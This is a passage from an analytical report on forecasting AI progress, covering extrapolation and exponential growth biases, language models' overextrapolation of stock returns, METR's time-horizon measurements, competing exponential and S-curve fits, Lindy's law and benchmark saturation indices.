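The test has weaknesses too. When persistence is low, a sensible forecaster hardly revises, so *b* is hard to estimate in the conditions where the laboratory error is largest. A random mistake in a recorded forecast also moves the revision and the error by the same amount in opposite directions, which looks like overreaction. To guard against this, Bordalo and his co-authors related errors at one horizon to revisions at another, and still found the negative pattern. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, object that individual coefficients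 for inflation forecasts change over time, which neither the standard theory of rational forecasting nor the leading theory of overreaction predicts. Like Halperin and Mazlish's test, this one can't show that past growth caused a mistake.

### Underestimating compound growth

Suppose a quantity doubled from 50 to 100 last year and will keep doubling every year. In five years it will reach 3,200. Someone who adds last year's gain of 50 each year will forecast 350. Researchers call this mistake exponential growth bias.

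The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar studied it in the 1970s. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise his 1975 experiments with Sabato Sagaria, in which people continued series that grew exponentially. If the true series was *y* = *e*^(*bx*), where *b* sets the growth rate and *x* counts the periods, people's answers closely followed

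*y* = α × *e*^(β*bx*)

with α equal to 1 or slightly more, and β usually below 0.2. So people did not draw a straight line. They applied a steady growth rate, but far too low a one. Where a quantity was due to double five times, they expected it to double about once at most, so in the example above they would have forecast no more than about 200. Showing people more data points did not improve their answers.

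Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, invite readers to predict the 1980 value of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. The best prediction is 22,026, but someone with a β of 0.2 would predict about 400.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people about a country with 1,000 Covid-19 infections. Participants told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 infections after 30 days, when the right answer was about a million. Others were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, and their median estimate was 256,000. For growth of 9% a day, the median estimate was 5,000 and the right answer was about 13,000.

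In terms of Wagenaar's β, the median participant used roughly 0.4 of the true exponent, since growth from 1,000 to a million is about ten doublings and growth from 1,000 to 15,000 is about four. Participants who heard the doubling time used about 0.8. Warnings help much less than a better choice of units. HSLU (2020), the Lucerne university where the researchers presented the work, reports that people who know about the bias underestimate growth just as badly as people who don't.

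The bias also affects people's estimates of recent growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

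Logarithmic charts can reduce people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, or lead them to overestimate it. Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A team at the University of Salzburg showed 122 people the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the total after 30 days. Those who saw logarithmic charts came close to the right answer. But in another experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, partly because they misread the small marks between the labelled values.

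Some writers think exponential growth bias explains why people keep underestimating AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the pattern "exponential blindness". The bias could plausibly explain forecasts that are too low across the board, although Todd said his own forecasts were cautious because he doubted that the faster trend would last. It is also little help in judging whether people overstate the gap between fast and slow areas.

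### How one forecaster makes both errors

Judging how long unusual growth will last is a separate task from working out what growth adds up to, so one person can get both wrong. To see which error wins, measure growth in doublings. Suppose an area normally grows by *n* doublings a year, and last year it grew by *j* doublings more than that. If true persistence is *p*, the jump adds *Pj* further doublings over the next *h* years, where *P* = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ʰ. The forecaster assumes a persistence of *q*, which gives *Q* instead of *P*. She also counts only a share *c* of the total growth, as Wagenaar's participants did. Then

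outcome = *hn* + *Pj*

forecast = *c*(*hn* + *Qj*)

outcome − forecast = (1 − *c*)*hn* − (*cQ* − *P*)*j*

For a steady exponential, *j* is zero and only (1 − *c*)*hn* remains, so the forecast is always too low and the shortfall grows every year. For a noisy series that normally grows slowly but has just jumped, *n* is small and *j* is large, so the forecast is too high if (*cQ* − *P*)*j* exceeds (1 − *c*)*hn*.

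The table compares two such areas over three years. As in the earlier coding example, the true persistence is 0.3 and the assumed persistence is 0.8. The value of *c* is 0.4, roughly the share implied by the median answer to Schonger and Sele's question about 26% growth.

| | Steady area | Area that has just jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth (doublings a year) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Growth last year (doublings) | 1 | 2.2 |
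| Forecast for three years | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Outcome after three years | 8-fold | 2.7-fold |

The forecaster is too pessimistic about one area and too optimistic about the other, and she expects the slower one to grow faster. In the area that jumped, her two errors, assuming too much persistence and compounding incorrectly, partly cancel. If she had made only the first error, she would have forecast 23-fold growth there instead of 3.5-fold. A researcher who saw only her actual forecast might conclude that her extrapolation bias was mild.

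Better tools can therefore expose overreaction. If the forecaster works with doubling times and *c* rises to 0.8, her forecast for the steady area improves to 5.3-fold, but her forecast for the jumping area gets much worse, at 12-fold. People who follow AI closely often use doubling times and logarithmic charts, so overreaction may be the larger danger for them, while exponential growth bias may be the larger danger for the general public.

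The result depends on *c*, which varied widely between experiments. If *c* is below about 0.32, this forecaster's prediction would be too low even for the area that jumped, and Wagenaar's participants were usually below 0.2. The result also depends on the jump being mostly temporary, and some jumps are not. After o3 sharply raised the best FrontierMath score, a forecaster who expected progress to return to its earlier pace would have been badly wrong, because the best score later reached 94%.

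### Language models extrapolate too

AI systems now rank among the best forecasters, and people increasingly ask them for predictions, including about AI. If these systems share people's biases, they are a weaker check on human judgment than they seem. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared biases with data from Forcerank, a website that ran contests in which people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the previous 12 weeks of returns for the stocks in each of 1,283 contests and asked it to rank them. They removed the company names so that the model could not recall how the stocks had done.

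Stocks that do well one week tend to do slightly worse the next, so a good forecaster would rank recent winners lower. GPT-4o ranked them higher, giving most weight to the latest weeks, and its rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed. The correlation between its rankings and the human ones was 0.28. People reacted more strongly to losses, while the model gave more weight to recent gains. The model also extrapolated when it saw price charts instead of numbers, and when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow.

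Chen and his co-authors then generated artificial series with different levels of persistence, much as Afrouzi and colleagues had done for people. GPT-4o extrapolated too much at every level, even when high values tended to be followed by low ones, and it overextrapolated relatively more for less persistent series. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly when forecasting the whole American stock market. Their forecasts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67, so averaging several models would remove little of the bias.

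The researchers tried asking the model to reason step by step and telling it to avoid behavioural biases. The most effective method was to have it reflect on a well-known study of investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions, which cut the bias by about 30%. GPT-4o was also overconfident. Its 80% ranges for monthly returns contained the actual return 69% of the time, compared with 78% for ranges taken directly from the historical data.

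These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and bare columns of numbers are an unusually narrow basis for a forecast. Chen and colleagues cite other studies in which GPT models successfully predicted daily returns from news headlines. Anyone using a newer model to forecast AI progress can run the artificial-series test on it first, since the true persistence is known and scoring takes minutes.

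## Exponential curves and S-curves fitted to AI progress

AI progress follows no known rule, so forecasters fit curves to past data and disagree about which one to extend. Some fit an exponential, which keeps doubling at a steady pace. Others fit an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then levels off. The two curves can look alike for years but lead to very different forecasts.

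Most of this argument is about measurements by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people often treat the results as a measure of the whole field. The dispute is therefore mostly about level error, and much less about the gap between fast and slow areas.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

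Benchmark scores stop at 100%, but a task can always be longer, so METR measures how long a task an AI system can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

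For each system, METR fits a curve to these results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = *eˣ* / (1 + *eˣ*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one.

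This logistic curve describes one system's results on tasks of different lengths. The dispute is about whether horizons also follow a logistic curve over the years.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies widely between tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

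### A doubling time that keeps changing

In its original March 2025 paper, METR plotted the logarithm of the best systems' horizons against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line, which meant that the horizons had grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
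|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the faster growth came from a change in METR's task set. It grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But growth also sped up on the old tasks, so the new ones cannot explain all of the speed-up.

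Extrapolating an exponential with the 89-day doubling time gives a 295-fold rise in horizons after two years, compared with a 13-fold rise for the 196-day doubling time. The first forecast assumes that the whole speed-up will last, and the second assumes that none of it will.

The newest points are also the least certain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained to show where its limit lay. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

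In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find a good programmer who was free for a month. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 very long tasks in the January set.

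### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper in February 2026.

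A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of the fitted inflection date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the fitted curve should level off near 200 minutes, a little over three hours. METR's exponential passes that level within months.

Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential improvement plausible.

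### Why the two fits disagree

METR fitted a line and Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same time horizons, but they measured error differently. METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, in minutes or hours.

Suppose a curve gives half the true value for two models, GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). On a log scale, the errors are equal, at one doubling each. In minutes, they are 2.7 and 86.5, so after squaring, the second counts about a thousand times as much as the first. A least-squares fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

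Those last few models happen to look like the middle of an S-curve, which is nearly straight. Between February and November 2025, the leading horizon rose from 56 minutes to 94, 109, 138 and then 173, a nearly steady gain of about 13 minutes a month. But that rise is also 1.6 doublings in 268 days, or one every 165 days, which is exactly the rate METR found on the same tasks for the whole period since 2023. So the same data can look like the start of a slowdown on a linear scale and like continued exponential growth on a logarithmic one.

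Logarithms seem the better choice here because the measurement errors grow with the horizon. METR's interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, roughly a factor of four in each case. Least squares in minutes would make sense if the errors were the same number of minutes at every horizon.

Ge and colleagues also compared the curves by their mean squared error in the horizon, where lower is better. The S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential 340. They concede that the comparison is unfair, because the S-curve was fitted to minimise this error and METR's line was not. Their own results show how much that matters. They tried a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's curve as a special case, so it would have fitted at least as well as METR's if both had been fitted to minimise this error. It scored 2,875, more than eight times METR's score,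 because they had fitted it to the success rates on individual tasks instead.

None of this proves that the exponential will continue. An S-curve well short of its inflection is almost the same as an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, and even at the inflection it is lower by only a factor of two. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, spans about a factor of two in each direction. METR says that fitting a logistic to the early part of a curve is therefore unstable, with small changes in the data producing very different ceilings. The similarity between the curves is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, and also a reason not to treat the lack of a slowdown as evidence that no ceiling is near.

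### S-curves that multiply

Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which is more interesting because it comes with a cause. They suggest that recent progress mixes two technologies. One is the base model, which developers improved by adding data and computing power. The other is reasoning, in which developers train the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, and which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula is

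horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model, and makes a strong one much better. With METR's data, the base curve passed its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just in time to hide the slowdown in base models.

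They then prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections multiply together. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve passes its inflection, and levels off after the last one. Each curve adds one unit to the growth rate before its inflection and almost nothing afterward. With three curves, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time before the first inflection, 7-fold after it, 2.7-fold after the second, and hardly at all after the third.

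*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example of progress that continued through a series of technologies and then stopped. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they neared their limits, and a better engine replaced each of the first two. Ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record stopped there because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next engine.

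The theorem guarantees a plateau only because it fixes the number of curves in advance. If new curves keep arriving, growth need not slow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. The growth rate of the theorem's product can also only fall, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. Their full formula can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term starts near zero and then grows, but that is how a newly arrived curve behaves. The data therefore already include at least one new curve arriving, and the forecast rules out any more.

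### What later models scored

The plain S-curve failed quickly. Its ceiling of about 200 minutes was below METR's 289-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks. METR published that estimate in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the paper's data ended with a model from the month before. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Alexander puts the paper first in what he calls a hall of fame of misidentified S-curves, because the next model after the analysis exceeded its forecast.

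This comparison is a little unfair because the new tasks raised some recent estimates. If the ceiling rose by as much as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be about five hours. That is still less than half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but about equal to the bottom of that model's wide interval.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released in early 2026 could not refute it. The model puts the reasoning curve at half its ceiling in June 2026 and the base curve beyond half, so together they could raise the horizon by less than a factor of four from then on. If horizons double every 131 days, they would exceed that limit in late February 2027, or at the beginning of December 2026 if they double every 89 days.

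METR's evaluations since then show no sign of a plateau, although they are less precise than a horizon estimate. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. It could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and judged the advance to be roughly on trend. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and concluded, in a summary published in November (METR, 2026), that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

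METR published its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

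The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder where success is vague or slow to appear. Gaps like this between capability areas matter for spread error, but a single round of tests cannot show whether this one is widening or closing.

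### Whether every doubling is the same size

A curve fitted to time horizons is meaningful only if doublings at different task lengths are comparable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the performance of all the systems, then related that difficulty to human completion time with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

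Task difficulty for AI systems rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Models that included this slowdown also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight-line version did, on all 12 measures.

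They do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. The flat stretch mainly affected systems from the GPT-4 period.

Their result matters more for the future, because METR's tasks reach only to about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond that. If difficulty barely rises over the next range of task lengths, time horizons will jump without any unusual gain in ability. If it rises sharply, horizons will stall and the chart will look like an S-curve, even if the systems are improving as fast as ever.

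The human timings are another source of error. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those timings through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed a lot. Including failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

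### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR's tasks come from a few related fields. Epoch AI, the research organisation mentioned earlier, tried to cover more ground by combining existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

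*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the formula can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. If model X beats model Y on an easy benchmark, and model Z beats model X on a hard one, Z ranks above Y even if Y was never tested on the hard benchmark. The zero point is arbitrary and is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

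The scores on each benchmark flatten as models approach the top, but the joint scale kept rising. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the units a meaning, the researchers related them to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

Under the conversion formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 125 days, close to METR's 131 days since 2023. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the formula was fitted to METR's figures.

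Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress had changed. The best fit had a break in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's trend sped up, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

They then tested a simple forecast on past data. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They had deliberately picked the least favourable date, so the miss shows how a trend fails when a new S-curve begins but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The forecast's level was too low, whereas people usually worry that extrapolation will overestimate progress.

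A single number per model cannot show spread error, because it averages over the differences between capability areas. Those differences remain in the gaps between a model's actual benchmark scores and the scores predicted from its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Researchers could track these gaps by area over several years to see whether the areas ahead of the joint scale stay ahead.

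### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Even if the data do not show which curve is right, a forecaster still has to estimate how long the trend will last. Alexander agrees that no exponential lasts forever, but he objects to assuming that a trend will bend just when someone happens to be looking at it. He writes that the United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level out, but they kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power also wrongly predicted that growth would level out. The best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it, as an engineer can calculate the top speed of a ramjet. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

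The reasoning starts from ignorance. Suppose you come across a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. You have no reason to think you arrived at a special moment, so your arrival is equally likely to fall anywhere between two eruptions. If *t* is the time already elapsed and *u* is the share of the full wait that this represents, the full wait is *t*/*u*, with every *u* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The wait ends within a further time *s* if *t*/*u* is less than *t* + *s*, which requires *u* to be more than *t*/(*t* + *s*). So

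chance of ending within *s* = *s* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

| Ends within | 1 year | 2 years | 7 years | 21 years | 63 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5% | 22% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but under this rule seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the probability of a longer run falls too slowly as its length increases. Seven years is also a very imprecise forecast, with a middle 90% range of about four months to 133 years.

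The 22% also depends on the shape of the distribution. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving a further time *s* is (*t*/(*t* + *s*)) raised to some power. Under the argument from ignorance, that power is 1. If it were 2, the mean really would be seven years, the median would be 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years would be 40%.

The estimate also depends on the trend's starting date. If the trend began with GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 18%. If it is the faster pace that began in 2024, it is only about two years old and the chance is 50%. The rule doesn't specify which of these trends to use. It also assumes that people observe a trend at a random point in its life, but they start to study a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late.

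Company growth allows a rough test of this rule. Under it, a company that has beaten the median for three years running should have a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of beating it in the fourth year, and after five years the chance should be 83%. In the records Chan and his co-authors studied, the actual chances were only about 60% for sales growth and 50% for earnings growth, and they rose slightly with the length of the run.

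This is strong evidence against using the rule to predict relative growth, such as whether coding will keep improving faster than computer use. The rule may work better for the pace of a whole field, which averages over many accidents like the unlucky year that ends a company's run, but seven years of AI progress provide only one case to judge by.

### Whether a trend without a known cause is evidence

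Other critics reject any forecast that only extends a line. They argue that a trend continues only as long as its causes do. A bath that has filled steadily for ten minutes may be seconds from overflowing, and past water levels do not show how high the rim is. The physicist David Deutsch made a general version of this argument in a TED talk, where he called theories without explanations a worse obstacle to science than theories nobody can test. On this view, neither METR's exponential nor Lindy's law is evidence about the future, and a forecaster who cannot say what drives a trend should not claim to know when it will end.

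The strict form of this claim goes too far. A company's record alone did help predict its sales growth, but it barely helped predict its earnings growth. How well a trend alone predicts the future depends on how persistent it is, which can be measured where there are enough past cases, but AI has very few.

A causal model is not necessarily safer either. Ge and colleagues' two-part model has a cause for each bend in the curve, but its plateau depends on the guess that no third technology will arrive. Alexander argues that people who forecast a plateau should either model the causes, including the growth of data centres and how fast algorithms improve, or explain why they do not use the default rule.

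In November 2026, METR reported that AI systems now speed up AI research, a possible cause of continued growth. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's joint scale. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

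## Why benchmark scores flatten

Most capability areas have no measure like METR's time horizon, only benchmarks, and the best score on almost any benchmark eventually levels off. A forecaster then has to work out whether AI has stopped improving at the task or whether the benchmark can no longer measure the improvement.

### Three causes of a flat score

One cause is saturation. The top systems score so close to the benchmark's ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 94%.

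Another cause is stagnation, in which methods stop improving while scores are still far below the ceiling. Researchers may also have stopped using the benchmark. A record rises only when someone tests a better system and publishes the result, so an unused benchmark's record stays flat however good the newest systems are.

The right forecast depends on why scores flattened. Stagnation is a reason to expect slow progress until someone finds a better method. If the benchmark is saturated, ability may be growing as fast as ever, and a harder test would show it. If researchers have abandoned the benchmark, its flat scores are not evidence either way.

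Saturation also distorts scores long before they reach the ceiling. Suppose that α × (*C* − *D*), the scaled gap between capability and difficulty in Ho and colleagues' formula, starts at −3 and grows by 1 every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The yearly gain rises from 7 points to 23 and then falls back to 7, although capability grows at the same pace throughout. A forecaster who looked only at scores would think progress was speeding up in the third year and nearing its end in the sixth.

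The same effect can create a false gap between the rates of progress in two areas. Suppose that coding and computer use improve equally fast, but the coding benchmark is in its third year on this table and the computer-use benchmark is in its sixth. Coding has just gained 23 points and computer use 7, so the forecaster wrongly concludes that coding is improving faster.

### What a thousand score histories look like

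The broadest historical record is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022). The paper draws on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. It traces the best score over time wherever the record had at least five entries spread over a year or more. This left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, since a benchmark with several scoring rules has several histories. A clustering program sorted the histories by shape.

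| Shape of the history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early flattening | 378 | 35% |
| Standstill, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The jumps are the most useful part for a forecaster because they show that the score hadn't reached its ceiling when it was flat. In more than a fifth of these histories, a flat stretch was a poor guide to what came next. Ott and colleagues suggest that some jumps happen because methods spread between fields. Researchers took convolutional networks from vision to text, and later took transformers from language to vision. Such borrowing could pull a slow area back towards the average, much as competition does to company profits.

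Of the 619 histories with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) later jumped. That rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular flat score will jump, because the early-flattening group mixes all three causes and nothing in the data separates them. The researchers also rescaled every history to run from 0 at its lowest score to 1 at its highest. A benchmark that rose from 60% to 65% and stayed there therefore has the same shape as one that rose from 60% to 99%, although only the second is likely to be saturated.

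A new score can also move a benchmark from one group to another. Suppose a benchmark's best scores run 50, 60, 61, 61. On the stretched scale they become 0, 0.91, 1 and 1, which is early flattening. If the next score is 90, the scores become 0, 0.25, 0.28, 0.28 and 1, which looks like a standstill followed by a jump. Some of the 378 histories may have changed groups since the data ended in 2022.

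Requiring five record scores also excluded five of every six benchmarks, including most of those that researchers abandoned early. The table therefore understates how often scores flatten because people lose interest. Leaving out companies that no longer exist distorts growth data in a similar way. Researchers' attention to benchmarks is very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%.

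Even for the popular benchmarks, many scores are missing. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found 14 that reported record results. They estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all records, though with only 14 papers the estimate is rough. Missing records can make a steady rise look like a plateau followed by a jump.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks for language models, chosen mostly because AI developers report them often. It defines saturation as the point where the top systems' scores are statistically alike and close to the ceiling. If the scores are alike but far from the ceiling, it uses the term stagnation, as does this report.

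Their index compares the first and fifth best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, written as fractions:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, meaning how far apart two equally good systems would typically score by luck:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *m* )

Normally *m* would be the number of test items, *n*. Akhtar and her co-authors use √*n* instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items, and the largest would hardly ever look saturated if *m* were *n*.

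For scores of 0.92 and 0.90 on 1,000 items, the two products are 0.0736 and 0.09, which add up to 0.1636. Dividing by √1,000, or about 32, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.072. The gap of 0.02 is 0.28 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.28²), or about 0.93.

| Scores | Items counted (*m*) | SE | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 32 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
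| 0.92 and 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.32 and 0.30 | 32 | 0.116 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The choice of *m* therefore moves the same benchmark from one end of the scale to the other. A deeper problem is that the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. In the last row, five systems that fail two thirds of a test get a higher index than five that answer nearly all of it correctly. The researchers have no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they use the best score itself, and by that standard the top systems are always close to the ceiling. In their own examples, Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has an index of 0.92 with top scores of 98% to 99%, while LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%.

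Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 qualify. A benchmark with 1,000 items and a top score of 92% qualifies if fifth place is less than about 4.5 points behind first. If they had counted all 1,000 items, the gap would have to be under one point. When they tried the full count, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29 saturated benchmarks.

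A benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula for the saturation index. The same two scores, 0.92 and 0.90, give an index of 0.93 on a test with 1,000 items and 0.46 on one with 100,000. But a larger test can also distinguish between systems that a smaller one can't.

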